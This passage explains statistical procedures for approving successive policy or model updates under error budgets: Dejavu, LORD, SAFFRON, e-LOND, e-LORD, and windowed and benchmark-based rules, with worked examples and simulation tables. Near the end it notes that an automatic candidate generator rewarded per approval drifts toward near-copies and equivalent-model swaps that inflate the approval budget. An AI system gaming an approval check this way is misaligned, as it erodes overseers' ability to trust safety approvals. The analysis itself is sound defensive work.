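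Fischer and colleagues showed that these charges are slightly higher than FWER control requires. They multiply each charge by one minus the remaining budget, a factor that starts at 0.95 when α = 0.05. The FWER can then reach α when all candidates are exactly at the safety threshold. E[V] is above α in that case, because some lifetimes contain more than one unsafe approval. It cannot exceed α/(1 − α), the same limit as for fallback, because each charge is multiplied by at least 1 − α.

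### Dejavu, a lifetime guarantee for reinforcement learning

Tangri and Calliess (2026) apply fallback to reinforcement learning in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*. Their method, Dejavu, is for policies that learn in a simulator and are then deployed in a real environment, which the simulator may represent badly. Each step of an episode can incur a cost, and a policy is unsafe if its expected total discounted cost in the real environment exceeds a fixed limit.

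Dejavu tests a candidate on episodes recorded by the incumbent, so an untested policy never acts in the real environment. It uses a form of importance sampling that weights each step separately. The estimate for one episode is

X = Σ_t γ^t · min(ρ_t, ρ_max) · c_t

Here c_t is the cost at step t and γ is the discount factor, 0.99 in the experiments. The weight ρ_t is the usual probability ratio for the actions up to step t, with their probability under the candidate policy divided by their probability under the incumbent. Dejavu caps ρ_t at ρ_max so that X has a known maximum.

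The test takes the form of a bet against the claim that the candidate is unsafe. Let Y_n be the estimate X for the n-th episode, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let m be the cost limit on the same scale, less a small allowance for steps beyond the end of the recording. The capital K starts at 1 and changes with each episode:

K_n = K_{n−1} · (1 + λ_n(m − Y_n))

The algorithm sets the stake λ_n before it sees episode n. Low costs increase the capital and high costs reduce it. If the candidate is unsafe, the average of Y_n is above m, so the capital cannot grow on average. The capital is therefore an *e-value*, a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most one if the candidate is unsafe. Dejavu promotes a candidate when its capital reaches 1/α_k. By Ville's inequality, the probability that an unsafe candidate ever reaches this level is at most α_k. This bound covers all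 sample sizes at once, so Dejavu can check after every batch of episodes and stop as soon as the candidate passes. It can also abandon a candidate that is unlikely to pass within the data budget, which may lose a good policy but cannot cause an unsafe promotion.

After a refusal, Dejavu keeps the recorded episodes and tests the next candidate on them. Tangri and Calliess call the tests that share one incumbent a *stream*. A later test in a stream is not valid given the earlier refusals, because those refusals reveal something about the shared data. Dejavu therefore fixes all the levels of a stream before it collects any data, and counts the level of every test the stream could contain toward the total error bound, even if the test never takes place. When a candidate passes, the stream ends, the next one starts with fresh data, and the level of the successful test moves to the first test of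 the new stream.

In the experiments, the budget for promotions was α = 0.075. The schedule allocates half of this to the first stream, and Dejavu reserves half of that share for later tests. The first candidate is therefore tested at a level of 1.875% and needs a capital of about 53 to pass. If it passes, the next is tested at 2.7%, and the level approaches 4.8% in an unbroken run of promotions. If the first candidate fails, the second is tested at 0.94%.

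The lifetime theorem adds 0.025 for the possibility that the initial policy, which Dejavu tests on its own episodes, was unsafe. The probability that any policy ever deployed is unsafe is therefore at most 10%, however poor the simulator. The earlier argument about E[V] also applies to streams, so the expected number of unsafe promotions is at most 0.075/0.925, or about 0.081.

### How Dejavu performed

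Tangri and Calliess compared four methods on three tasks: making a robot run within a speed limit, steering a robot around hazards, and crossing a small grid with icy tiles. They simulated the "real" environments too, and deliberately made the training simulators too optimistic. They ran each method with 20 random seeds per task.

| Method | How it updates the policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dejavu | Trains in the simulator, tests on the incumbent's real data | Met its lifetime guarantee on all three tasks, with more reward than the other safe methods |
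| High-confidence policy improvement | Proposes an update from a fifth of the real data, tests on the rest | Safe, but hardly improved |
| SPiDR | Trains in varied simulators with a penalty where they disagree, deploys without a test | Safe, with less reward than Dejavu |
| Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) | Learns directly in the real environment | Highest reward, but often exceeded the cost limit |

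High-confidence policy improvement had no lifetime budget. It ran about thirty tests per seed, each at 7.5%, a higher level than any Dejavu test uses, and still made far less progress. Dejavu's advantage must therefore come from other features, such as unlimited training in the simulator and the reuse of test data. SPiDR's safety depended on a penalty that Tangri and Calliess tuned for each task using trial runs in the real environment, while Dejavu needed no such tuning.

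Twenty seeds are too few to confirm a 10% limit. Even if none of the 20 runs on a task had deployed an unsafe policy, the true rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The guarantee therefore has to depend on the theorem and its assumptions.

One of these assumptions did not hold exactly in the experiments. The theorem requires that the importance weights never exceed the cap, which was about 2.7. When they do, capping makes the candidate's cost look lower than it is, which favours unsafe promotions. The operator can check this because the average capped weight is 1 if the assumption holds and lower if it doesn't. It was 0.98 on the icy grid, 0.92 for the navigating robot and 0.80 for the running robot. If a fifth of the weight were missing at every step, capping could in theory hide a cost of up to 20 for the running robot, against a limit of 5. The real error was probably much smaller,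 because the missing weight builds up late in an episode, when discounting has made costs small. Still, for that task the evidence of safety comes mainly from the separate episodes that Tangri and Calliess used to measure each deployed policy's true cost.

The theorem also requires candidates to be trained and chosen without the current incumbent's real data or test results. This requirement is easy to meet with a separate simulator, but it rules out an agent that studies its latest failures before proposing a change.

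Dejavu assumes that episodes are independent and that the environment's dynamics never change. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that many production systems run without resets and under changing conditions. If conditions change, a policy that was safe when Dejavu approved it can become unsafe without any new approval, and no choice of test levels protects against that.

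## How do LORD and SAFFRON limit the share of approvals that are unsafe?

Online fallback passes a successful test's level to the next test but never adds to the original budget. *Alpha-Investing* (Foster and Stine, 2008) adds to the budget after each approval. This makes sense if the operator wants to limit the share of approvals that are unsafe, because each safe approval lowers that share and so allows more errors within the limit.

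The *alpha-wealth* is the budget still available, and it typically starts at α. The operator picks a level α_t for the t-th test. Refusing the candidate lowers the wealth by α_t/(1 − α_t), so the wealth must be at least that large before the test. Approving the candidate raises the wealth by α. For example, if α and the current wealth are both 5%, a test at a level of 1% leaves the wealth at 3.99% after a refusal or 10% after an approval.

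A candidate exactly at the safety threshold fails with probability 1 − α_t, so the expected charge is α_t, the same as the chance of an unsafe approval. Therefore E[V]/(E[R] + 1), the modified FDR with one added to the denominator, is at most α. Foster and Stine proved that this limit holds at the moment of each approval, such as the hundredth, as well as at test numbers fixed in advance.

### LORD

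Ramdas, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory*, give a simpler way to see why approvals can pay for tests. Let R_t be the number of approvals in the first t tests, and consider the ratio

(α_1 + α_2 + … + α_t) / max(R_t, 1)

The numerator is the expected number of unsafe approvals if every candidate were unsafe and each test erred as often as its level allows. Some candidates are safe, so the ratio tends to overestimate the unsafe share. The operator can calculate the ratio without knowing which approvals were unsafe, and can choose the levels so that it never exceeds α.

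Javanmard and Montanari designed LORD ("levels based on recent discovery") on this principle. Ramdas and colleagues improved it to LORD++, which later papers often just call LORD. The operator chooses a starting wealth W_0, no greater than α, and decreasing weights γ_1, γ_2, … that sum to one. If τ_j is the test number of the j-th approval, the level of test t is

α_t = W_0·γ_t + (α − W_0)·γ_{t−τ_1} + α·(γ_{t−τ_2} + γ_{t−τ_3} + …)

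where only approvals before test t count. Each approval starts a new alpha-spending schedule, which runs alongside the older ones. The initial schedule can spend W_0 in total, the first approval adds α − W_0, and every later approval adds α. Total spending therefore never exceeds α·max(R_t, 1). The first reward is smaller because max(R_t, 1) equals 1 both before and after the first approval. The original LORD paid the smaller reward every time.

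As an example, take α = 5%, W_0 = 2.5% and the weights 1/(j(j+1)) from the previous section. The first three levels are 1.25%, 0.42% and 0.21%. Suppose the first two tests refuse their candidates and the next two approve. The fourth and fifth levels are then

α_4 = 2.5%/20 + 2.5%/2 = 1.38%

α_5 = 2.5%/30 + 2.5%/6 + 5%/2 = 3.0%

With the same weights, the fifth level would be 0.17% under plain alpha-spending and 0.83% under fallback. LORD's levels for the first five tests add up to 6.25%, so the ratio of that total to the number of approvals is 3.1%. If no later update is approved, the levels shrink and the ratio rises towards 5% without reaching it.

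LORD's levels never exceed α, because the weights in the formula come from different places in the sequence and add up to at most one. The levels are highest after a long unbroken run of approvals, when LORD is almost the same as an ordinary 5% test. Each approval raises later levels by the same amount whether the update is trivial or a large improvement.

### SAFFRON

LORD counts the significance level of every test against its error budget, although only unsafe candidates can cause unsafe approvals. If half the candidates are safe, much of the budget covers errors that cannot happen. *SAFFRON* (Ramdas, Zrnic and colleagues, 2018) estimates how much of the budget was used on unsafe candidates and counts only that amount.

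The estimate uses the high p-values. A candidate exactly at the safety threshold has a p-value above 0.5 half the time, while a clearly safe candidate rarely does. So if 30 out of 100 p-values are above 0.5, about 60 of the candidates are probably unsafe. SAFFRON does the same calculation with test levels instead of a count of candidates. It adds α_j/(1 − λ) to a running total whenever candidate j's p-value is above a cutoff λ. It keeps that total divided by max(R_t, 1) at or below α.

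With the default λ = 0.5, it works as follows:

1. The operator chooses W_0 and the weights as for LORD, but SAFFRON multiplies all the spending schedules by 1 − λ, which halves them.
2. If a candidate's p-value is above λ, every schedule moves on to its next, smaller weight.
3. If the p-value is λ or less, the schedules stay where they are, even if the evidence is too weak for approval.
4. If the p-value is at or below the test level, SAFFRON approves the candidate and starts a new schedule.

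As a formula,

α_t = (1 − λ)·[W_0·γ_{a_0} + (α − W_0)·γ_{a_1} + α·(γ_{a_2} + γ_{a_3} + …)]

where a_j is one plus the number of p-values above λ since the j-th approval, and a_0 counts from the start. If the result is greater than λ, SAFFRON uses λ instead.

The table continues the example, with p-values made up to fit it.

| Test | p-value | Alpha-spending level | LORD level | SAFFRON level | Outcome |
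|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 2.5% | 1.25% | 0.63% | All refuse |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.83% | 0.42% | 0.21% | All refuse |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.42% | 0.21% | 0.21% | All approve |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.25% | 1.38% | 0.83% | All approve |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.17% | 3.0% | 2.08% | All refuse |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.12% | 1.10% | 2.08% | All refuse |
| 7 | 0.015 | 0.09% | 0.59% | 2.08% | Only SAFFRON approves |

SAFFRON's level starts at half of LORD's but is higher by the sixth test, because the fifth candidate's p-value was at most 0.5 and testing it therefore used none of SAFFRON's error budget. If that p-value had been above 0.5, SAFFRON's sixth level would have been 0.73%, below LORD's.

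SAFFRON therefore does best when many candidates are safe, and worst when many are clearly unsafe. A clearly unsafe candidate nearly always has a p-value above 0.5, so SAFFRON counts twice its test level toward the error limit. If every p-value before the first approval is above 0.5, SAFFRON's test levels up to then are exactly half of LORD's. Tian and Ramdas addressed this with ADDIS, the FDR counterpart of ADDIS-spending, which discards such candidates without counting them toward the limit.

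In simulations of 1,000 independent tests, Ramdas and colleagues found that SAFFRON's power rose faster than LORD's as the share of candidates that deserved approval grew. When that share was small, the two had similar power in some settings. In these simulations, every candidate that deserved refusal was exactly at the threshold, where SAFFRON's estimate is most accurate. A developer whose failed updates are usually much worse than the incumbent should expect less power from SAFFRON.

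SAFFRON's levels can also rise far above α. In the example, if every candidate were approved from the start, the level would be 1.25% times the number of approvals, reaching 5% after four and the cap of 50% after forty. A candidate exactly at the safety threshold would then have a 50% chance of passing. This is compatible with controlling the FDR because one unsafe approval among 41 is a share of only 2.4%. An operator who finds this risk unacceptable can choose a smaller λ, which lowers the cap.

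Alpha-investing is the special case of SAFFRON's accounting in which λ equals the test level. SAFFRON then deducts α_t/(1 − α_t) for every refusal, as Foster and Stine do.

### Why the modified FDR stays below α

The proof for LORD resembles the one for alpha-spending and also requires each test to be valid given the past. Here, the past means the earlier decisions that determined α_t. Let V_t be the number of unsafe approvals in the first t tests. Then

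E[V_t] ≤ E[sum of levels for unsafe candidates] ≤ E[sum of all levels] ≤ α·E[max(R_t, 1)]

The first inequality follows as it did for alpha-spending. The second holds because levels are never negative, and the third is LORD's spending rule. Dividing by E[max(R_t, 1)] gives a modified FDR of at most α. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON Under Positive, Local Dependence* (Fisher, 2022) defines the metric with this denominator, which gives a slightly stronger guarantee than E[R_t] + 1 would.

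For SAFFRON, the past also includes which p-values were above λ. Given that past, an unsafe candidate has a p-value above λ with probability at least 1 − λ. Its expected charge is therefore at least α_t, and the same chain of inequalities holds with charges in place of levels.

As with alpha-spending, a developer can learn from every earlier result if each test uses fresh data. But the guarantee covers only the modified FDR. The FDR can be much higher, as in the earlier example where the modified FDR was 1% and the FDR was 50%.

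### What control of the full FDR needs

An unsafe approval counts more toward the FDR when there are few other approvals in the same lifetime. Ramdas and colleagues prove that LORD and SAFFRON control the FDR under two additional conditions. The p-values must be independent, as for ADDIS-spending, and the rule must be *monotone*, meaning that extra approvals never lower a later level.

To see why these conditions are enough for LORD, pick an unsafe candidate j and imagine the same lifetime with its p-value changed to zero, so that it is certain to pass. Let R* be the number of approvals in this imagined lifetime. If the candidate really did pass, nothing changes and R* = R. If it failed, the extra approval can only raise later levels, so R* is at least R. With U_j equal to 1 if candidate j passes and 0 otherwise,

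E[U_j / max(R, 1)] = E[U_j / R*] ≤ E[α_j / R*] ≤ E[α_j / max(R, 1)]

The first inequality uses independence, because R* no longer depends on candidate j's p-value. Summing over all unsafe candidates shows that the FDR is at most the expected value of LORD's ratio, which never exceeds α. The original alpha-investing rule is not always monotone, so its guarantee covers only the modified FDR.

Fisher showed that positive dependence can replace independence. Roughly, positive dependence means that a low p-value for an unsafe candidate makes low p-values for other candidates more likely, so errors tend to occur in lifetimes with many approvals. Each test must still be valid given the information that determined its level. Testing candidates in batches is one way to ensure this. Tests in the same batch can share data if the operator sets their levels using only the results of earlier, independent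 batches.

Fisher also proved that a continuous p-value can be valid given the past only if it is independent of the information used to set its level, or if a more powerful p-value exists that is independent of that information. Efficient tests that reuse data from earlier decisions will therefore usually violate this condition.

Training policies on earlier results can break the FDR guarantee even if every test uses fresh data. An unsafe policy, once deployed, may collect poor training data for its successors, so fewer of them pass. In the proof, changing candidate j's failure to an approval would then reduce the number of later approvals, and R* could be smaller than R.

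For example, suppose a LORD system with the settings above alternates between long runs of candidates exactly at the safety threshold, which count as unsafe, and single candidates that are obviously safe. If an unsafe candidate ever passes, it ruins the training data and no later candidate passes. Each long run uses up nearly all the wealth, so the chance of an unsafe approval is about 2.5% in each of the first two runs and 5% in each later one. By the end of the run that follows the tenth safe approval, the modified FDR is just under 5%, as the theorem guarantees, but the FDR is about 10%. A real system is unlikely to face a sequence this unfavorable, but the usual FDR theorem doesn't cover systems whose approvals affect the quality of later candidates.

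Reusing test data can undermine the modified FDR guarantee as well. Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, point out that reinforcement learning developers may be tempted to evaluate many policies on the same recorded data because deploying a new policy is costly. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *e-GAI*, simulated 500 tests in which the data for each test were correlated with those for nearby tests. SAFFRON's FDR rose far above the 5% target, while LORD's stayed below it, although no theorem guarantees LORD's result for such data.

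### E-values allow more dependence

Before e-values, an operator could control the FDR under any dependence with r-LOND, a relative of LORD. It divides every level by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t, which is 5.2 at the hundredth test and 7.5 at the thousandth. Xu and Ramdas removed this penalty for tests that produce e-values, such as the betting test in Dejavu. Their procedure, e-LOND, approves the t-th candidate if its e-value is at least 1/α_t, where

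α_t = α·γ_t·(R_{t−1} + 1)

The proof is short. Let E_j be the e-value of candidate j. If an unsafe candidate j passes, then α_j·E_j is at least 1, and the final number of approvals, R, is at least R_{j−1} + 1. Summing over the unsafe candidates therefore gives

V / max(R, 1) ≤ Σ α_j·E_j / (R_{j−1} + 1) = α·Σ γ_j·E_j

Each E_j has an expected value of at most 1 and the weights sum to at most 1, so the FDR is at most α no matter how the e-values depend on one another.

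Some kinds of data reuse are still unsafe, because each e-value must have an expected value of at most 1. As with Dejavu, candidates can share a data set only if the developer designed and chose them without using it.

e-LOND has less power than LORD to approve safe candidates. In LORD, each approval starts a new schedule from its largest weight, while in e-LOND it only raises the multiplier on a weight that keeps shrinking. At the fifth test in the example, the level is 0.5% in e-LOND and 3% in LORD. If every fifth candidate passes, the levels at the hundredth test are 0.01% and 0.28%, though weights that fall more slowly would narrow the gap. An e-value of 1/α is also usually harder to reach than a p-value of α.

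Zhang and colleagues offer a compromise, a family of procedures called e-GAI that require e-values to be valid given past decisions. Its main member, e-LORD, keeps the following sum at or below α:

α_1/(R_0 + 1) + α_2/(R_1 + 1) + … + α_t/(R_{t−1} + 1)

Under e-LORD, each test uses a fraction of the remaining error budget, and a test at a given level uses less after more approvals. A test at a level of 1% uses 1% of error budget before the first approval, 0.33% after two approvals and 0.05% after nineteen. Each approval reduces the amount only for later tests, and the total budget never grows. LORD instead divides the sum of all test levels so far by the current number of approvals, so each new approval also reduces the amount counted for earlier tests.

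That caution fixes the problem in the training-data example, because an unsafe approval adds at most 1/(R_{j−1} + 1) to the final unsafe share, whatever happens afterwards, and e-LORD has already allowed for that amount. The same argument works for ordinary p-values that are valid given the past, so an operator who tests every candidate on fresh data can control the full FDR without e-values.

Another member of the family, e-SAFFRON, tests promising candidates without using any of its budget. With its default settings, this applies to any candidate with an e-value of at least 10, and in exchange the total budget drops from 5% to 4.5%.

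In the simulations with correlated data, e-LORD and e-SAFFRON had much more power than e-LOND, and the p-value versions had more power than LORD. This is surprising for procedures that never earn new wealth, and tuning may explain part of it. Zhang and colleagues recommend setting the initial spending fraction in proportion to 1/T, where T is the total number of tests, which is unknown for a system with an open-ended life. They ran the p-value competitors on default settings. On records of New York taxi use, with a 10% target, e-LORD flagged 47 anomalies, e-SAFFRON 46 and e-LOND 33. The shares of these outside the known unusual periods were 8.5%, 8.7% and 6.1%, respectively. e-SAFFRON lost a little power because anomalies were rare.

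For a system that updates its policy, the choice of procedure depends mainly on where the candidates and the test data come from:

| Test data | Candidates | Procedure | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh for each test | Unaffected by earlier results | LORD or SAFFRON | FDR and modified FDR |
| Fresh for each test | Trained on earlier results | LORD or SAFFRON | Modified FDR |
| Fresh for each test | Trained on earlier results | e-LORD, e-SAFFRON or their p-value versions | FDR |
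| Shared between tests | Designed without the test data | e-LOND or r-LOND | FDR |
| Shared between tests | Trained on the test results | None of these | None |

### Recent improvements

Plain e-LOND looks only at whether each e-value passed. A near miss counts the same as no evidence, and an overwhelming result earns no more than a bare pass. Xu, Fischer and Ramdas (2026), in *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values*, recover some of this lost evidence with "closed" e-LOND. Before approving a candidate, it considers every set S of candidates so far that might be the unsafe ones. It approves only if, for each S,

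(share of approvals that are in S) ≤ α·E_S

Here E_S is γ_1 times the e-value of the first candidate in S, plus γ_2 times that of the second, and so on.

With α = 5% and the weights used above, both versions require an e-value of 40 to approve the first candidate. If the first candidate passes, plain e-LOND requires 60 from the second, while closed e-LOND requires 20. If the first candidate fails with an e-value of 20, plain e-LOND requires 120 from the second and closed e-LOND requires 60. Closed e-LOND approves every candidate that the plain version does, and sometimes more, under any dependence between the e-values. It also controls SupFDR, so the FDR limit holds at every stopping time.

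The computing time for each decision grows with the square of the number of tests so far. Xu and colleagues also developed a faster improvement, donation e-LOND, whose computing time grows only with the logarithm of that number. The difference matters for streams of many thousands of hypotheses. It hardly matters for a system that tests a few hundred policies, because collecting the data takes far longer than the calculation.

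All these procedures make one final decision per candidate. *Safe, Always-Valid Alpha-Investing Rules For Doubly Sequential Online Inference* (Yao, Sun and Gang, 2025) covers the case where an operator runs several comparisons at once while data are still arriving. At each decision time, the operator can choose either option in a comparison, keep collecting data or drop the comparison. Wealth earned in one comparison is available to the others immediately, and continuing or dropping a comparison doesn't count as an error.

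Their method controls the *false selection rate*, the expected share of choices that pick the worse option. For policy updates, this differs from the FDR because deciding that the incumbent is better also counts as a choice. If a system correctly decides 95 times that the incumbent is better and approves five candidates that are all worse, only 5% of its choices are wrong, but every policy it approved is unsafe.

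## Can the error budget be limited to a time window or tied to proven improvement?

Every procedure so far uses a single error budget for the system's whole life. Under alpha-spending the test levels eventually become tiny, and under LORD they recover only when candidates pass. An operator can avoid this by limiting errors over a recent period, such as the past year. Another option is to add to the budget only when a test has confirmed a real improvement. Feng and colleagues developed both ideas in a 2019 study of diagnostic software.

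The study responds to a proposal from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency had approved only "locked" algorithms, so every later change needed a separate review. Under the proposal, a manufacturer would agree with the agency on a protocol for changes and could then deploy any update that satisfied it. Feng and colleagues asked what statistical rule such a protocol should contain.

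In this framework, the manufacturer proposes one new model at each time point, for example every month. The manufacturer may use all earlier data and decisions to design the model, but the test uses only data collected after the proposal. The test is repeated on the accumulating data at each time point until a deadline, and a model that has not passed by then drops out.

### Comparing candidates with every earlier version

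A candidate is acceptable relative to another model if it is at most ε worse on every performance measure and better on at least one. Feng and colleagues count an approval as unsafe if the candidate is not acceptable relative to *any* one of the previously approved models, not just the current one.

The reason is bio-creep. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the test compares each candidate only with the incumbent. Ten approved updates, each losing the tolerated 0.05, can lower sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software detects) from 0.95 to 0.45. Each approval is correct by the definition in use, so V, the FWER, the expected number of unsafe approvals and the FDR are all zero. A stricter test level would not help, because none of these approvals is an error. If candidates also have to be acceptable relative to all earlier approved versions, a correctly approved version cannot be more than 0.05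 below the best of them on any measure, however many updates there have been.

Requiring each update to improve at least one measure does not by itself prevent a gradual decline in both. If one update lowers sensitivity by 0.025 and raises specificity (the share of healthy patients the software clears) by 0.0125, and the next raises sensitivity by 0.0125 and lowers specificity by 0.025, the two together lower both measures by 0.0125.

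Feng and colleagues compare a candidate with many earlier models without dividing the test level among the comparisons. They test in a fixed order, from the oldest model to the newest, and stop at the first failure. If the candidate is unacceptable relative to some of these models, it can be approved only if it passes the test against the first such model. It passes that test with probability at most α_k, so every comparison can use the full level.

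This works well for software that only makes predictions, because the operator can run every old model on the same new patients. Feng and colleagues exclude software that affects the outcomes it is judged on, such as programs that recommend treatment. A policy also affects the outcomes it is judged on, so to compare a candidate with a policy from three years ago, the operator would have to run the old policy again or estimate its performance by importance sampling, which becomes less reliable the more the two policies differ.

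Drug trials show how a wide margin permits bio-creep. Fleming (2008), in *Current issues in non-inferiority trials*, considers a standard antibiotic that cures 80% of patients and a 300-patient trial that must rule out a cure rate 15 points lower. A new drug that cures only 70% would pass 18% of the time and could then become the standard for the next trial. In a real trial, the antifungal voriconazole had a success rate of 23.7%, against 30.1% for the comparator. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −12 to −0.1 points, so voriconazole would have passed with a 15-point margin even though the data suggested it was worse. An FDA advisory committee found the evidence inadequate.

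How often bio-creep occurs depends on the candidates. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated sequences of drug trials and found that bio-creep was rare, except when the comparator's effect changed between trials. Software is probably more prone to it, because a developer can produce updates quickly and adapt them to earlier results.

A fixed reference point offers partial protection and is less demanding. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, recommends basing margins at least partly on the comparator's original trials against placebo. The equivalent for a policy is a performance floor, applied alongside the comparison with the incumbent. The floor limits the total loss but does not protect gains above it.

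### A budget that returns

The *bad approval count* is the expected number of unsafe approvals in a window that ends at time T:

BAC_W(T) = E[number of unsafe approvals from time T − W to time T]

With an infinite window, the expected number of errors in the window is E[V], the expected number since the start. Keeping E[V] below α also keeps the family-wise error rate (FWER) below α, and the rule amounts to alpha-spending.

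With a window of W periods, only the levels of tests whose deadlines fall inside the window must sum to at most α. Once a test's deadline is more than W periods old, its level returns to the budget, whether or not its candidate passed. The proof applies the alpha-spending argument to one window at a time.

Feng and colleagues used α = 0.2 and W = 15 in their simulations, so the window covers 16 time points, the current one and the 15 before it. An operator who divides the budget evenly can run every test at 0.2/16, or 1.25%, for as long as the system exists. Under the alpha-spending schedule α/(k(k+1)) with the same α, the hundredth test would run at 0.002%.

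A finite window no longer limits lifetime errors. At 1.25% per test, a system that keeps testing unsafe candidates can make one unsafe approval every 80 periods on average. Over 200 periods the expected number can reach 2.5. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is then 92%, and it approaches 100% as testing continues. The finite window instead guarantees a maximum error rate per unit of time, which an operator could state as "at most one unsafe approval in 80 months, on average".

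The 20% limit on a window's chance of containing an unsafe approval also applies only to windows chosen in advance. It does not apply to a window that someone investigates because an accident occurred in it. *Online Control of the False Discovery Rate under "Decision Deadlines"* (2021) notes a similar problem for the FDR among recent tests, which is harder to control than the ordinary FDR at stopping times that depend on the data, because control at the end of the sequence drops information needed for control at earlier times.

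Finally, the window counts approvals rather than the time a policy spends in use. An unsafe policy approved 17 periods ago has left the window but may still be in use. The comparison with all earlier versions limits the damage somewhat, since the next approved candidate must also match the good versions from before the mistake, but the unsafe policy stays in use until such a candidate passes.

A shorter window allows higher levels and more errors per year. Feng and colleagues warn that W = 1 can lead to bad long-run behaviour and that an infinite window is too strict in most cases. They suggest simulating plausible rates of improvement to choose a value in between.

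### Forgetting gradually

Ramdas and colleagues also wanted to limit the influence of the distant past, but for procedures that control the FDR. They describe two problems with a permanent account. In *alpha-death*, a long run of failed tests uses up nearly all the wealth, after which the system can approve almost nothing, however good its later candidates are. In *piggybacking*, a long run of successes builds up so much wealth that the system makes a string of errors when good candidates become scarce. The lifetime FDR stays within its limit because the early successes outweigh the errors, but the unsafe share of recent approvals rises sharply.

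Their solution, the *decaying-memory FDR*, gives each approval less weight as it ages. At every test, the operator multiplies the old totals of approvals and unsafe approvals by a discount factor δ and adds the new result. With δ = 0.99, an approval loses half its weight after 69 tests.

Decay reduces piggybacking because old successes stop allowing new errors. To recover from alpha-death, Ramdas and colleagues let the system skip tests until the weighted number of approvals is close to zero, then start again with a full budget. They also suggest resetting the budget at fixed dates, such as the start of each year or quarter. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (2021) adapts LORD so that its significance levels never shrink toward zero, and the same change works for SAFFRON and ADDIS.

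These methods suit alarms and short-term forecasts, where an old mistake soon stops mattering. They suit policy updates less well, because the last approved policy keeps making decisions. If that policy is unsafe and the system then skips tests, the weighted count of unsafe approvals falls towards zero while the policy continues to harm people.

The bad approval count avoids both problems more simply. Budget returns after failures as well as successes, which prevents alpha-death, and there is no piggybacking because successes add no extra budget.

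### Paying only for proven improvements

The bad approval count can be too strict for an operator who accepts occasional setbacks as long as the system improves overall. For this case, Feng and colleagues reward progress with extra budget, as alpha-investing does, but they define progress more narrowly. An approved model becomes a *benchmark* only if a second test shows that it is superior to the previous benchmark, with no margin. They then define two ratios over the window:

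Bad approval ratio = unsafe approvals / (1 + new benchmarks)

Bad benchmark ratio = false benchmarks / (1 + new benchmarks)

A false benchmark is one that is not superior to the benchmark before it. As with the modified FDR, the rule limits the expected numerator divided by the expected denominator. The levels of the approval tests in the window can add up to at most α × (1 + the number of new benchmarks). With α = 0.2, the limit is 0.2 with no new benchmarks, 0.4 with one and 1.0 with four. The same limit has to hold for every shorter window, because a benchmark can leave the window before the tests it allowed.

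The FDR would divide by the number of approvals instead, and a developer could easily inflate that number. Suppose model A has a sensitivity of 0.82 and a specificity of 0.80, and model B has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.82. With ε = 0.05, each is acceptable relative to the other. The developer can submit A, then B, then A again, and every approval is correct. Each approval adds to the error budget under an FDR procedure, although the software never gets better. With the SAFFRON settings used earlier, forty such swaps in a row would raise the level of the next test to its cap of 50%. Benchmarks prevent this because A and B cannot each be superior to the other.

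The weakness affects any FDR-controlled approval process in which the proposer chooses what to submit. A software developer or an automatic procedure that generates candidates can add easy updates to the queue, whereas a scientist who screens 10,000 genes cannot add thousands of easy true discoveries to the genome. This can happen without any intent to deceive. A generator that is rewarded for each approval will tend towards near-copies of the incumbent, because near-copies pass a test with a margin. Easy updates are even easier to find if safety means staying above a fixed floor, since any minor variation on a policy well above the floor will pass. Feng and colleagues note that manufacturers have also used pointless changes to extend patents, sell supposedly improved products and make comparisons harder for competitors.

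Counting benchmarks leaves some of the incentive in place, because a developer could split one large improvement into ten small ones and earn ten rewards. But proving a gain one tenth as large takes about a hundred times as much data, so proving all ten would take about a thousand times as much data as proving the single large one. Inflating the count this way is therefore much harder than inflating it with near-copies.

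Another remedy is to weight approvals by importance. Ramdas and colleagues allow each test a weight, set in advance, that is used when counting both total and unsafe approvals. A trivial update with a weight of 0.1 then earns about a tenth of the usual reward. But if the update turns out to be harmful, it also counts as only a tenth of an error, so the developer should not set the weights.

In their later study of reused test data, Feng and colleagues made proof of improvement part of the approval test. After each approval, the next candidate had to beat the original model's AUC by a further 0.01. This rule prevents bio-creep and swaps between equivalent models. It also blocks useful changes that leave accuracy the same, such as a cheaper or simpler model, and it ends all approvals once accuracy nears its maximum.

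### Six approval rules in simulation

Feng and colleagues compared six rules on simulated diagnostic software, with sensitivity and specificity as the measures and ε = 0.05 for both:

- *Blind* approves every update.
- *Reset* tests each candidate against the latest approved model at a level of 5%.
- *Baseline* tests each candidate against the first model at 5%.
- *BAC* limits the bad approval count, with α = 0.2 and W = 15.
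- *BABR* limits the bad approval and benchmark ratios, each at 0.2, with the same window.
- *Fixed* keeps the first model forever.

They ran each rule 50 times in each scenario. In the deterioration scenario, candidates followed the alternating pattern described above for 200 time points, losing 0.025 on one measure and gaining 0.0125 on the other. In the periodic scenario, candidates improved for 15 time points, then alternated between 10 time points of decline and 10 of improvement until time 100. In the accumulating-data scenario, the developer retrained the same kind of model on a growing data set for 40 time points.

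The first number in each cell is the highest average number of unsafe approvals in any window. The second, which Feng and colleagues call cumulative utility, is the sensitivity of the model in use, averaged over the whole run.

| Rule | Deterioration | Periodic | Accumulating data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Not reported | 15.00; 0.762 | 3.84; 0.922 |
| Reset | 1.18; 0.761 | 0.02; 0.791 | 0.08; 0.840 |
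| Baseline | 0.06; 0.781 | 6.30; 0.766 | 0.10; 0.845 |
| BAC | 0.00; 0.784 | 0.00; 0.787 | 0.02; 0.825 |
| BABR | 0.00; 0.784 | 0.00; 0.787 | 0.04; 0.825 |
| Fixed | 0.00; 0.788 | 0.00; 0.697 | 0.00; 0.574 |

Reset showed bio-creep in the deterioration scenario. It approved about nine updates, and sensitivity ended at 0.715, compared with 0.788 for the original model. BAC and BABR approved about one update each and ended at about 0.78, slightly worse than Fixed, because the margin permits a small loss.

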